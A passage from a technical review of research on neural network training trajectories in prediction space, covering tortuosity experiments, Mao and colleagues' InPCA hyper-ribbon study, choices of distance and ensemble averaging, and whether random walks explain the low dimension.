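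Krishnagopal tested whether tasks that combine more factors lead to less direct paths. In the simplest experiment, small networks received ten random numbers and had to output the signs of the first k. The number of classes in this task grows with k, which is a confound. In a second version, the networks only had to output whether the number of positive values among the first k was odd or even, so there were two classes for every k. Two further experiments applied the same odd-or-even rule to images. One used properties of simple rendered shapes from the dSprites dataset, and the other used three CIFAR-10 photographs placed side by side, each showing an animal or a vehicle.

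| Task | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, 180 epochs | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.84 | 2.05 |
| Signs, every 20th checkpoint only | 1.09 | 1.35 | 1.54 | 1.71 |
| Odd or even, stopped at 75% accuracy | 1.01 | 1.72 | 1.87 | 4.18 |
| Odd or even, 300 updates | 1.27 | 2.88 | 3.15 | 5.14 |
| dSprites shapes, 35 epochs | 3.01 | 4.93 | 7.13 | – |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, near 70% accuracy | 1.54 | 4.41 | 8.13 | – |

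Tortuosity rises with k in every row, but the size of the rise is harder to interpret where training stopped at a fixed accuracy. Networks with k = 1 reached 75% after about two updates on average, while those with k = 4 needed about 175. A path with a single step always has a tortuosity of 1, so very short runs look direct whatever the task. The CIFAR-10 comparison has the same problem, as one of its five runs with k = 1 has a tortuosity of exactly 1.000. The runs of 300 updates and the dSprites networks avoid this problem because training lasted equally long for every k, though accuracy then differed between tasks. The pattern appears under both kinds of control, so run length alone is unlikely to explain it.

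Replacing the Bures distance with two other measures preserved the average ordering, but the full ordering held for only eight or nine of the ten random starts.

Krishnagopal also used the local form of the Bures distance, called the quantum Fisher information, to measure how strongly a slight change in each input moves the state. In a task where two of eight inputs mattered, those two accounted for 22% of this sensitivity before training and 93% after.

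Across 120 new runs, and within tasks of the same k, networks with more tortuous paths also changed more after training, both during 30 further epochs and when Krishnagopal slightly perturbed their weights. Displacement predicted neither change. A simple explanation for the first result is that a network still fluctuating at the end of training has a longer path because of it and will probably keep fluctuating. Krishnagopal controlled for the task but not for how fast the representation was moving in the last epochs.

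In a final experiment, Krishnagopal changed the optimiser to favour updates that move the internal state little for a given reduction in the loss. At about the same accuracy, tortuosity was 1.90, compared with 2.66 for Adam and 2.08 for plain gradient descent. The modified optimiser took more steps than Adam, 66 against 47 on average, so its more direct path was not due to a shorter run. Natural gradient descent, which instead measures each update by its effect on the predictions, reached 1.99, too close to the modified optimiser's result to distinguish the two. When both had the same 120 updates and the same limit on step size, the difference was clear, with 2.51 for the modified optimiser and 3.52 for natural gradient descent. The networks were very small and could move in only 24 directions in weight space.

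Unlike predictions, internal states depend on how a network represents its function. Reordering or rotating the hidden units in the same way at every checkpoint leaves tortuosity unchanged. Rescaling the units and adjusting the next layer to keep the outputs the same changed tortuosity by a small amount, 2.4% on average, but would not change the network's position in prediction space.

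## The experiment that found a shared low-dimensional manifold

Mao and colleagues devised their trajectory distance for one large experiment. They trained thousands of image classifiers, placed every checkpoint in the same prediction space and asked how many dimensions the points filled. The training and analysis took about 60,000 GPU-hours. They posted the results as a preprint in May 2023 and published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2024.

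### Networks and settings

Most of the experiment used CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues chose six networks that could fit all the training images under most training methods. The errors in the table are medians over all the runs they kept.

| Network | Design | Weights (millions) | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Each unit receives input from the whole previous layer | 3.8 | 1.5% | 39.7% |
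| AllCNN | Convolutional: small filters slide across the image | 0.4 | 0.1% | 15.4% |
| Small ResNet | Convolutional, with shortcuts between layers | 0.3 | 0.6% | 17.6% |
| Large ResNet | Same design, more and wider layers | 43.9 | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| ConvMixer | Convolutional, with very large filters | 0.6 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | Self-attention between patches of the image | 9.5 | 0.3% | 32.7% |

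They trained each network with three optimisers: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SGD with Nesterov's acceleration (which carries over part of the previous steps), and Adam. Each update used a batch of 200, 500 or 1,000 images. Some runs used weight decay or data augmentation. They ran each combination from ten random starts.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, rose in proportion to the batch size. With SGD it was 0.1 for batches of 200 and 0.5 for batches of 1,000, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the batch size. The starting weights of all the networks were also drawn by the same default rule.

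Mao and colleagues count the random initialization as part of a configuration, which gives them thousands of configurations. Grouping runs that differ only in their initialization, as in the rest of this account, leaves about 300.

The ImageNet part was much smaller. It used three networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer), each with a single training recipe. Each ResNet had five random initializations and the transformer had three, for a total of 13 runs. These runs produced 792 checkpoints, about 61 each.

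### The runs left out

On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues started 3,120 runs, 520 for each network, and kept 2,296. They give two different reasons for dropping the other 824 (26%). When describing the training procedure, they cite numerical errors during the updates, but in the caption of the chart counting the missing runs, they write that these networks never improved on 90% error, the level of random guessing. The large ResNet and the vision transformer lost the most runs.

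Because failed runs were dropped, the results describe only training that works at least in part. For the two networks with the most failures, they mainly describe the settings that suited those networks. A failed network that stayed at ignorance throughout would have added no new dimension, but one whose weights blew up could have made extreme predictions far from all the others.

A second filter limits the comparison of whole trajectories to runs that reached zero training error. Four of the six networks have a median training error above zero, so the filter, read literally, removes at least half of the runs for each of those four.

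The remaining 2,296 runs supplied 151,407 checkpoints, about 66 each. Mao and colleagues saved them more often early in training, when predictions change fastest.

### How much three axes preserve

InPCA gave the following explained stress.

| Predictions on | Dimensions of prediction space | Checkpoints | First 3 axes | First 50 axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 450,000 | 151,407 | 76% | 98% |
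| CIFAR-10 test images | 90,000 | 151,407 | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet training images | 49,950,000 | 792 | about 84% | 96% |

Measured by the sum of squared entries in the centred distance table, the three-axis figures are about 94%, 86% and 97%. The eigenvalues fall off over a very wide range. Mao and colleagues call this shape a hyper-ribbon. An ordinary ribbon has a great length, a small width and a far smaller thickness, and a hyper-ribbon continues this pattern through many more dimensions.

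The ImageNet figure is the highest, but it is the weakest evidence because its 792 points come from only three configurations and can never need more than 791 axes. The CIFAR-10 result, in which 50 of a possible 151,406 axes achieve nearly the full score, is much harder to attribute to having few points. Even there, large distances, such as those between early and late checkpoints, dominate the score, so networks at the same stage of training could still differ in many small ways that barely affect it.

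On CIFAR-10, the first axis is space-like and follows the distance to truth, which is half the training loss. The second axis is time-like and the third is space-like. On ImageNet, all three axes are space-like. Mao and colleagues say they usually find this when they embed few points.

They also suggest that the three axes reflect three directions associated with a path from ignorance to truth: the straight line between its ends, the direction in which it leaves ignorance and the direction in which it arrives at truth. To represent these directions, they used four points: ignorance, truth, an average of the checkpoints with progress near 0.2 and an average of those near 0.8. InPCA on these four points yields three axes, and they placed the other checkpoints by triangulation.

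For this test, Mao and colleagues left out checkpoints unusually far from truth. The three new axes preserved the distances between the remaining checkpoints about as well as the first eight axes of the original embedding. Axes built from two averages could hardly have done so well if the runs had scattered widely between ignorance and truth. The researchers suggest that the networks share a path because all of them fit the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last.

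### Every run leaves the geodesic

All the trajectories bend away from the geodesic, the shortest path between ignorance and truth. AllCNN stays closest to it and the large ResNet strays furthest. The trajectories lie farther from the geodesic on test images, and the fully connected networks and vision transformers end very far from it because many of their predictions remain wrong.

The leading InPCA axes capture most of the geodesic too. Mao and colleagues point out that natural gradient descent would follow this curve, and they infer that the low dimension is not a direct consequence of the ordinary gradient methods they used. The support for this inference is thin, because they calculated the geodesic instead of training networks with another kind of algorithm, and one smooth curve is little evidence of how widely real runs would spread.

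### Architecture separates the runs most

To compare whole runs, Mao and colleagues averaged the trajectory distances over random starts and applied hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the closest trajectories or groups until they all belong to one tree. The branches mainly matched the architectures. The four convolutional networks formed one cluster, and the fully connected networks and vision transformers formed another. Within each cluster, the average Bhattacharyya distance between checkpoints at equal progress was about 0.1.

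The optimiser and batch size had the second-largest effect on the runs. Among the convolutional networks, runs with Adam resembled one another more than runs with either form of SGD did. For the other two networks, the choice of optimiser made little difference, and data augmentation separated the runs instead. Weight decay had little effect on any of the networks.

A second analysis produced results consistent with the first. Mao and colleagues trained a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, to estimate the distance between two trajectories from their settings and their distances to the geodesic. They then shuffled the values of one factor at a time and measured how much less accurate the estimates became. Shuffling the architecture reduced accuracy the most, followed by the batch size and optimiser.

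The ranking depends on how widely each factor was varied. The six architectures are qualitatively different, whereas the batch sizes span a factor of five and weight decay has only one nonzero value for each optimiser. The experiment shows that ordinary optimiser settings matter less than the choice between a convolutional network and a transformer, but more extreme settings could matter more.

The distances within clusters are small compared with the 1.151 between ignorance and truth, but they behave like squared lengths, so comparing them directly makes the runs look closer than they are. Two networks are 0.1 apart if they agree perfectly on 91% of the images and, on the other 9%, one is certain of the right answer while the other has learned nothing. The median tube width is about half that, 0.05. As lengths, 0.1 and 0.05 are about 29% and 21% of the way from ignorance to truth, so the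 bundle of trajectories is clearly longer than it is wide, but not thin.

Cutting the tree at a distance of 0.05 separates nearly all the configurations, except some AllCNN networks and a few fully connected and ConvMixer networks. Most settings therefore have a detectable effect, even within one architecture, although it can be about as large as the effect of random initialization.

On test images, architecture matters more. Distances between trajectories are generally larger, and networks with the same architecture tend to make the same mistakes. The fully connected networks and vision transformers each split into two branches, one with augmentation and one without. Augmentation changes the convolutional networks only slightly, perhaps because sliding filters already respond similarly to an image and a shifted crop of it.

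Networks with the same test error can make different predictions. Fully connected networks with test errors of 30% to 40% can lie on different branches, far from one another. ConvMixer networks that eventually reach a low test error make much more similar predictions during training. Mao and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks, whose design builds in more assumptions about images, explore a smaller part of the prediction space.

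### Larger networks go further per update

The large ResNet has about 146 times as many weights as the small one, but their training trajectories are similar. After the same number of updates, the large network has made more progress, whichever optimiser it uses. ResNet-50 also moves ahead of ResNet-18 on ImageNet when both use the same training recipe.

"Faster" here means faster per update. An update to the large ResNet requires far more computation, so the ranking could reverse if both networks had the same computing budget.

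Mao and colleagues suggest that if small and large networks follow the same route and the small ones merely stop sooner, better training methods might make a small network as accurate as a large one. This is plausible because existing methods can shrink trained networks with little loss of accuracy. But they did not test the suggestion by training the small ResNet for longer, and a network with 0.3 million weights may be unable to make the predictions that one with 43.9 million makes later in training.

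### Checkpoints far from the common path

Some checkpoints lie well away from the others. Mao and colleagues examine those with a Bhattacharyya distance of more than 2 from truth, compared with 1.151 for ignorance. These networks have a cross-entropy loss above 4, which is worse than the 2.30 of a network that has learned nothing. The geometric mean of the probabilities they assign to the correct class is less than 2%.

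One group of about 1,500 outlying checkpoints has an error of 90%, the same as ignorance. An error curve would not distinguish them from ignorance, but InPCA does because they are confident in their wrong answers. They make up 1% of all checkpoints and come from 370 runs (16% of the total), though more than 85% come from just 145 of those runs. Over half of the networks involved later reached zero training error.

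Most of the outliers came from two kinds of training. Early in training, both forms of SGD with batches of more than 500 images produced about 35% of them. Later, Adam produced about 55%. For ConvMixer and the two ResNets, most of the outliers came from Adam, while AllCNN had none. Mao and colleagues speculate that Adam's outliers may be related to its tendency to produce higher test errors than SGD on images. The cause of the early outliers is also uncertain, because large batches were paired with high learning rates, and steps that were too long could have produced these outliers.

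These checkpoints probably also explain why the second axis is time-like. Without them, the three leading axes are all space-like. A confidently wrong network barely overlaps with truth, while ignorance overlaps with both, as the fair coin did with the two biased ones.

### Starting from random labels

Networks normally start near ignorance, so they might share a path only because they share a starting point. Mao and colleagues tested this by changing the starting point. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, using three different sets of random labels, and trained networks to fit each set. Then they restored the true labels and continued training.

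This experiment used only one configuration, AllCNN trained with plain SGD and no augmentation or weight decay. There were ten starts near each set of random labels. The first stage also followed a low-dimensional path, although the labels had no pattern to learn. For both stages together, three axes explained more than 87% of the stress.

A network that has fitted random labels classifies about one image in ten correctly and is confidently wrong about the rest. Its progress is therefore close to 0, although it is far from ignorance. The geodesic from there to truth also stays far from ignorance, never coming closer than a distance of about 0.84. Halfway along it, a typical image has a probability of one half for its random label and one half for its true label.

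The actual trajectories did come closer to ignorance, to a distance of 0.1 to 0.5. By a progress of 0.27 ± 0.15, which usually took no more than three epochs, most checkpoints were less than 0.15 from those of networks that had started at ignorance. The trajectories of two ordinary configurations are also about 0.15 apart, so by this standard the networks had joined the common path. They joined it at various points, rather than first forgetting all the wrong labels and then starting again from ignorance.

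On the test images, the networks that had first learned random labels approached the usual trajectories in the middle of training, then diverged again and finished with a higher test error. The random labels therefore had a lasting effect on these networks' predictions for new images, even though their predictions for the training images had nearly converged with those of the other networks.

The result rules out a shared starting point as the whole explanation, at least for this configuration. It does not show how a vision transformer or a network trained with Adam would return from the same place.

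### What "the same manifold" means

In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat at close range, as the surface of a sphere does. Mao and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the set of predictions that networks pass through during training. They base their claim on two measurements: a few InPCA axes reproduce most of the table of distances, and trajectories from different configurations stay fairly close together at equal progress. They did not fit a smooth surface to the predictions or test whether each checkpoint lies on one.

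The claim is about the paths that networks take during training, not everything they could predict. The networks that fitted random labels show that networks can reach the rest of the space. In the abstract of a later invited talk, Itay Griniasty, one of Mao's co-authors, wrote that deep networks can explore arbitrary hypotheses, but that a particular task and training algorithm lead them through only a tiny fraction of those available.

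The claim does not extend to weights, because many different weight settings give the same predictions. The experiment's random initializations could therefore lead to different final weights and still produce narrow tubes.

Mao and colleagues go further and write that the result suggests the optimisation problem in deep learning is inherently low-dimensional. This could help explain why training succeeds at all, but it does not yet make training easier, because they computed the axes from the predictions of networks they had already trained, and a direction in prediction space does not specify which weights an optimiser should change.

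### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment on image classifiers as of October 2026, although Mao and colleagues have released their data and code. The closest extension comes from largely the same group. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) added linear networks to the CIFAR-10 embedding. Each class score in these networks is a weighted sum of the inputs, which were either raw pixels or the output of a one- or two-layer scattering transform, which uses fixed filters.

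The linear networks did not fit the training images perfectly, but they traced a manifold quite similar to that of the deep networks. Two axes explained about 71% of the stress for all the networks together and about the same for the deep networks alone. Mao and colleagues then computed the axes from only the linear networks and projected all the networks onto them. The explained stress stayed close to its original level, though it was lower when they projected only the deep networks.

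A network can therefore follow much of the common path without learning any internal features, which suggests that the shared structure comes partly from the images and labels. The comparison reuses the deep networks from the 2024 experiment, so it does not check the original result. The paper has since appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Analytical characterization of sloppiness in neural networks*.

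*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) also embeds many training runs together, but for transformers that infer a linear rule from examples in their input. The paper represents each checkpoint by its outputs on a fixed set of inputs, as Mao and colleagues do, but applies ordinary PCA to the trajectories of all the transformers at once. The resulting plot also marks the positions of ridge regression, a general-purpose prediction rule, and a rule specialised to the training tasks. Some transformers come close to ridge regression partway through training and end near the specialised rule.

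These transformers differ in the number of distinct tasks in their training data, so the paper examines how changing the data alters the path. The CIFAR-10 experiment kept the data fixed and changed the network, so neither experiment replicates the other.

*Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), by other researchers, cites the 2024 result, along with evidence from weights and gradients, to argue that reducing training to a few dimensions is sensible. The paper studies low-dimensional embeddings of training trajectories, in particular the transition to chaos that earlier work described in such trajectories.

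## The same checkpoints under different distances and inputs

Mao and colleagues used the Bhattacharyya distance to draw their shared manifold. Another distance would arrange the same predictions differently, especially late in training. For example, suppose an image has two possible classes, and the probability of the correct class rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999. Each step cuts the probability of the wrong class by a factor of ten.

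| Measure | 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.99 to 0.999 | First step ÷ second | 0.9 to 0.999 directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean distance | 0.0162 | 0.000162 | 100 | 0.0196 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.0248 | 0.00235 | 10.5 | 0.0427 |
| Symmetrised KL divergence | 0.216 | 0.0208 | 10.4 | 0.466 |
| Squared difference in log-odds | 5.75 | 5.34 | 1.1 | 22.2 |

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). For two classes, this is the difference between the network's raw scores. All four measures behave like squared lengths, so the first step is 10 times as long as the second under Euclidean distance and about 3.2 times as long under the next two. In log-odds, the steps are almost equally long.

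Under Euclidean distance, training on this image looks almost finished once p reaches 0.99. Under the Bhattacharyya distance and symmetrised KL, the later steps remain visible but keep shrinking. In log-odds they stay about the same size, so a plot would give about as much room to the change from 0.999 to 0.9999 as to the one from 0.9 to 0.99. This overstates how easily the predictions could be distinguished using data. For neighbouring predictions, the squared difference in log-odds is the squared Fisher length divided by p(1 − p), so it is 4 times too large at p = 0.5 and 101 times too large at 0.99.

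The Bhattacharyya distance and symmetrised KL give nearly the same ratio between the steps from 0.9 to 0.99 and from 0.99 to 0.999, but they differ over the full range. The distance from 0.9 to 0.999 is 1.7 times the first step under the Bhattacharyya distance and 2.2 times under symmetrised KL. Relative to that step, an isKL plot therefore places a nearly trained network farther from a fully trained one than a Bhattacharyya plot does.

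### Ordinary PCA on the CIFAR-10 classifiers

Mao and colleagues also ran ordinary PCA on their CIFAR-10 checkpoints, using the squared Euclidean distance averaged over images. Three axes explained 91% of the variance for the training images and 86% for the test images. The corresponding InPCA figures of 76% and 63% are for explained stress, a different measure.

Explained variance normally uses the eigenvalues, while explained stress uses their squares. If three PCA axes explain 91% of the variance by the normal calculation, their explained stress is at least 83%, so PCA would still score higher than InPCA. However, Mao and colleagues describe explained stress as equivalent to PCA's explained variance "up to the square root". If they calculated the 91% from squared eigenvalues, PCA's explained stress would be 1 − √0.09, or 70%, which is lower than InPCA's.

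Even on a common scale, the percentages would not show which plot is better, because each measures how well a plot reproduces its own table of distances. A distance that shrinks most late differences almost to nothing may make its table easier to reproduce.

The two plots of the training predictions look quite different. PCA separates architectures whose trajectories are close together in Bhattacharyya distance. It also places the geodesic from ignorance to truth near the trajectories, although the geodesic is far from all of them in Bhattacharyya distance. The PCA plot does not show the cloud of confidently wrong checkpoints or the small differences between networks at the end of training.

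The table above accounts for the lost detail at the end. The cloud probably disappears partly because Euclidean distance is bounded. With ten classes, the squared distance from truth is 0.9 for ignorance and at most 2 for any network. In Bhattacharyya distance, the outlying checkpoints are more than 1.7 times as far from truth as ignorance is.

The position of the geodesic is harder to explain. A network that has fully learned half of the images and nothing about the rest has a squared Euclidean distance of 0.225 from the nearest point of the geodesic, which is 25% of the squared distance between ignorance and truth. In Bhattacharyya distance, the share is 18%. At least for this idealised network, then, the geodesic is relatively no closer in Euclidean distance, so it may look close in the plot because of the axes that PCA leaves out.

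The two methods agree more on the test images. Both show separate branches for the fully connected networks and vision transformers, and both place ConvMixer and the large ResNet nearer to truth. But PCA puts the small ResNet's trajectories close to the geodesic and does not show that AllCNN's stay closest to it.

Mao and colleagues conclude that PCA distorts the structure of the manifold. They judge it against Bhattacharyya distances in the full prediction space, which InPCA was built to preserve. Someone who cared about absolute errors in probability, which the Brier score is based on, could call the PCA plot accurate and the InPCA plot distorted.

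They also make a more independent argument, that Euclidean distance between probabilities does not match the Fisher metric. This is a good reason to distrust PCA over short distances. It does not settle whether to distrust PCA over long ones, where measures that all match the Fisher metric differ from one another.

Mao and colleagues did not include PCA on the square roots of the probabilities, which would have been a useful control because it matches the Fisher metric at close range without a logarithm. If its plot had resembled InPCA's, the local metric would explain most of the difference between the methods. If it had resembled the plain PCA plot, the logarithm would be the more likely cause.

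Ordinary PCA suits networks that predict plain numbers rather than probabilities, because the Bhattacharyya distance is proportional to the squared Euclidean distance when the noise is Gaussian with fixed width, as Quinn and colleagues show. Mao and colleagues therefore treat the prediction space as Euclidean and use PCA in their 2025 analysis of linear networks.

### Stretched endings and straightened geodesics

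Mao and colleagues drew an isKL plot for a subset of the CIFAR-10 runs. The trajectories fan out towards the end of training, and truth is infinitely far away. In smaller experiments, three isKL axes explained slightly more stress than three InPCA axes. Mao and colleagues suggest using isKL to study late training in detail, but did not do so themselves.

Another option is the geodesic distance on the product of spheres, which averages the angle between square-root vectors over images. Mao and colleagues write that this embedding maps geodesics to straight lines and might therefore lead to simpler coordinates. Geodesics become straight because angles along a great circle add up, as lengths along a straight line do.

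For this to work, the angles have to be squared before double centring, which treats the entries of the table as squared lengths. The angles between three evenly spaced points on a geodesic are in the proportions 1, 1 and 2. If these are treated as squared lengths, the points form a right-angled triangle, and the path turns a corner at its middle point. Mao and colleagues print the average angle without a square.

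Even ordinary PCA shows one important geodesic, the one from ignorance to truth, as a straight line. The wrong classes have equal probabilities all along it, so every point is a mixture of the two endpoints and lies on the line between them. A geodesic between two partly trained networks usually bends in probability space.

*Density estimation with LLMs* embeds LLaMA-2's successive estimates of a distribution rather than training checkpoints. The model updates its estimate as it reads up to 200 numbers drawn from the distribution. The paper used InPCA, which preserved about 90% of the Hellinger and Bhattacharyya distances, and also tried ordinary PCA. Two PCA axes preserved 83% of the pairwise Euclidean distances, and the path oscillated erratically, with no clear relation to the geodesic.

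With symmetrised KL, three axes preserved 87%. The first two alone made LLaMA-2's final estimate appear to stop well short of the true distribution, but the actual distance was small. The third axis was time-like, and the two points were about as far apart on it as on the space-like axes, so the separations nearly cancelled. The paper chose the Hellinger distance for its main plots, partly because this distance never produces time-like axes. Saturation is not a concern in these plots because each distance compares two distributions over only 100 bins.

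### Every distance has its own average

Other distances have their own averages, just as Euclidean distance has the plain mean and the Hellinger distance has the mean of square roots. Mao and colleagues compared six averages on 30 AllCNN networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They had trained them with plain SGD, without augmentation or weight decay. A group of networks that pool their predictions is called an ensemble.

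The third column below shows how each average combines two networks that give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5.

| Average | What it minimises | Average of 0.99 and 0.5 | Ensemble test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Squared differences in probability | 0.745 | 25.0% |
| Bhattacharyya centroid | Bhattacharyya distance | 0.816 | 23.1% |
| Mean of square roots | Squared differences in square roots | 0.816 | 22.8% |
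| Jeffreys centroid | Symmetrised KL | 0.836 | 22.7% |
| Geometric mean | Squared differences in logarithms | 0.909 | 20.9% |
| Harmonic mean | Squared differences in reciprocals | 0.971 | 18.9% |

All the means except the arithmetic one need rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The printed list of distances omits the squares for the geometric and harmonic means. The Bhattacharyya centroid has no simple formula and must be computed iteratively. It equals the mean of square roots when there are only two networks, but the two can differ when there are more.

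The error falls almost steadily as the averages lean further towards the more confident network. This can change the ensemble's classification. Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and two others give it 0.25, with "dog" as the only alternative. The arithmetic mean for "cat" is 0.497, so the ensemble chooses "dog". The geometric and harmonic means, normalized over the two classes, are 0.69 and 0.92, so either would make it choose "cat". Such averages help if the networks that firmly rule out a class are usually right.

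The ranking does not support any of the distances used for the plots. The harmonic mean is the centroid under a distance that weights a small squared change in a probability p by 1/p⁴, whereas the Fisher metric weights it by 1/p. The Bhattacharyya centroid has the second-highest error of the six. A distance can accurately measure how easily two networks could be distinguished from data and still imply a mediocre way of combining them.

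The size of the effect is also doubtful. An error of 25.0% is high for AllCNN, since three quarters of its runs in the main experiment had an error of 20.3% or less without any averaging. The missing augmentation may explain part of this. According to the text, the averages combine networks after the same number of updates, but according to the figure caption, the networks have the same progress. The journal version calls the harmonic mean "slightly better" than the arithmetic mean, although the gap is 6.1 percentage points.

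Other experiments have mostly compared the arithmetic and geometric means. The geometric mean is equivalent to averaging the networks' raw scores, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) derives it as the natural way to combine models under the KL divergence. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) applied both means to the roughly one million smaller networks made by switching off different hidden units in one network. Across seven tasks, the test errors differed by at most 0.75 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for the AllCNN ensemble.

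*Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) likewise found very similar accuracies when the test data resembled the training data. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) found that, for ensembles of different kinds of networks, averaging raw scores was consistently more accurate than averaging probabilities. Calibrating each network first, so that its confidence better matched its accuracy, improved the average of the probabilities, but averaging raw scores was still more accurate. The direction of the AllCNN result therefore has some support, at least for mixed ensembles, but its size looks unusual.

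The choice of average also affects the tube widths. Mao and colleagues measured the widths from the arithmetic mean because it is quick to compute. In their InPCA plot of the 30 networks, the arithmetic and harmonic means lie furthest from the trajectories. The Bhattacharyya centroid has by definition the smallest average Bhattacharyya distance from the runs, so measuring from it could only reduce the average width. In preliminary tests, the arithmetic mean and the Bhattacharyya centroid gave similar results.

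### Fifty images instead of fifty thousand

Changing the probe set changes the prediction space. With 50 images, the space has 450 dimensions instead of 450,000. Mao and colleagues computed new InPCA axes from 5,000, 500 and 50 training images, and from 1,000, 100 and 10 test images. They then placed the checkpoints on these axes using the distances over all the images, and measured how much of those distances the first three axes preserved.

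With only 50 training images, the score was close to the original. With 500, or 1% of the training set, the plot was also qualitatively similar. The test images gave weaker results. The main text describes the scores as "consistently quite high" for both sets, but a figure caption describes the test scores as low and the test manifolds as more diffuse.

This difference is not surprising. Each of the 10 images has a tenth of the weight in every distance, so one test image on which some networks are confidently wrong can dominate the distances in the table. Most networks end up making the same correct predictions on the training images, so a small sample of those images is more likely to be representative.

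Mao and colleagues infer that their methods would work on very large datasets. The experiment supports only part of this, because it used small samples to determine the axes but still computed the positions from distances over every image. To save much computation, both would have to come from the sample. Their ImageNet analysis comes closer to this because it used only 50,000 of the 1.28 million training images throughout, but it did not compare the results with those from the full set.

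### Test predictions in training coordinates

Training and test predictions lie in separate spaces, with no distance defined between them. To show both in one plot, Mao and colleagues used what they call a "somewhat peculiar" trick. It relies on having the same checkpoints in both spaces. For checkpoints u and v it calculates

W′_uv = −½ (D′_uv − r_u − r_v + g)

where D′_uv is their distance on the test images, but the row means r and the overall mean g come from the training table. The eigenvectors of the training embedding then convert W′ into coordinates.

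In a subset of the CIFAR-10 networks, ten training axes preserved 52% of the pairwise test distances, compared with 56% for ten axes computed from the test distances themselves. Mao and colleagues conclude that networks that differ on the training images differ similarly on the test images. Much of this agreement probably reflects progress, which is almost the same on both sets. The scores do not show whether finer differences, such as those between optimisers, also carry over to the test images.

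Using the training means instead of the test means shifts every test checkpoint by the same amount, because each eigenvector's entries add up to zero. The distances between test checkpoints in the plot stay the same, but the gap between the training and test trajectories depends on which means the formula uses. A reader can compare the trajectories' shapes, but should not interpret the gap as a difference in predictions.

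### Merging a thousand classes

For ImageNet, Mao and colleagues also reduced the number of classes by multiplying each vector of 1,000 probabilities by a random matrix whose columns sum to 1. This gives a shorter vector that also sums to 1. If the matrix has no negative entries, the new vector is a probability distribution in which each class is a random blend of the old ones. The InPCA plot looked similar, though they give no score for the match.

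Blending classes can only reduce the Bhattacharyya distance between two predictions, because it discards information about which class a network favours. The plot keeps its shape if all distances shrink by about the same factor, but this is not guaranteed. A matrix with all entries equal would make every prediction uniform and place all the checkpoints at a single point. A less extreme matrix could still hide a disagreement over which of two classes is more likely, if it blends those classes in nearly the same proportions.

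## Whether the low dimension is an artefact of the method

Even if every measurement in the CIFAR-10 experiment is correct, the result may not reveal anything about neural networks. Training moves in small steps, so checkpoints saved close together make similar predictions and checkpoints saved far apart make different ones. PCA and MDS turn almost any sequence with this property into a smooth curve on a few axes, even if every step is random. The runs also start near ignorance and, when they succeed, finish near truth, so they necessarily resemble one another at both ends. If this objection is right, random paths with these properties would have produced the same high explained stress and the same gently curving plots.

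### A random walk fits on a few axes

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the clearest case, a walk in which every step goes in a new random direction. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost exactly at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two points on the walk is then simply the number of steps between them, for steps of length 1. The eigenvectors of the centred table are cosine waves, and axis k holds this share of the variance:

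6/(π²k²)

The first three axes account for 60.8%, 15.2% and 6.8% of the walk's variance, a total of 82.7%. Twelve axes account for about 95%, however long the walk is. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the prediction. An intermediate formula in the paper divides by the total variance before centring, which is three times too large, but Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then correct this by making the shares add up to 1.

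Three axes of a random walk give an explained stress of 91.7%, above the 76% that Mao and colleagues report for their CIFAR-10 training predictions.

The plots are just as misleading. After t of n steps, the walk's position on axis k is proportional to cos(πkt/n)/k. Because cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, the walk traces a parabola on the first two axes, although it has no preferred direction and no tendency to turn back. Plots of other pairs of axes show the looping patterns known as Lissajous curves.

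Not every sequence behaves like this. Momentum leaves the shares unchanged in a long walk, and a steady drift mainly adds one dominant axis. But a pull towards a fixed point can make a difference. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein write it as

x_t = (1 − α)x_{t−1} + ξ_t

where ξ_t is the random step and α is the strength of the pull. With α = 0.01, the walk stops moving outwards after about 50 steps and then wanders around a sphere, so the eigenvalues become more equal. With α = 1, successive points are independent, and three axes hold only about 0.3% of the variance of 1,000 points. For a low dimension to appear, points far apart in time must also be far apart in space.

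In the same 2018 paper, the pair compared these theoretical predictions with the weights of two trained networks. The eigenvalues for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet resembled those of a random walk with a strong drift, while those for a linear CIFAR-10 classifier looked more like those of a walk with a pull. Neither comparison involved the networks' own predictions. Mao and colleagues later cited the paper for the point that high-dimensional vectors are usually almost orthogonal, but they did not use its random walk as a baseline for their result.

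### One training run can reproduce the random walk exactly

The same table of distances can arise in prediction space. Suppose a network learns images one at a time, and its prediction for each image jumps from ignorance to truth. If two checkpoints have learned fractions f and g of the images, they differ on a fraction |f − g| of them. With ten classes, the Bhattacharyya distance between them is therefore

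1.151 × |f − g|

Apart from the scale, this is the same table as the random walk's. InPCA gives the same shares and the same parabola whatever order the network learns the images in. A run can therefore score 92% on three axes even if that order is completely random, so a low dimension for one run is almost no evidence of how the network learns.

### Horseshoes and phantom oscillations

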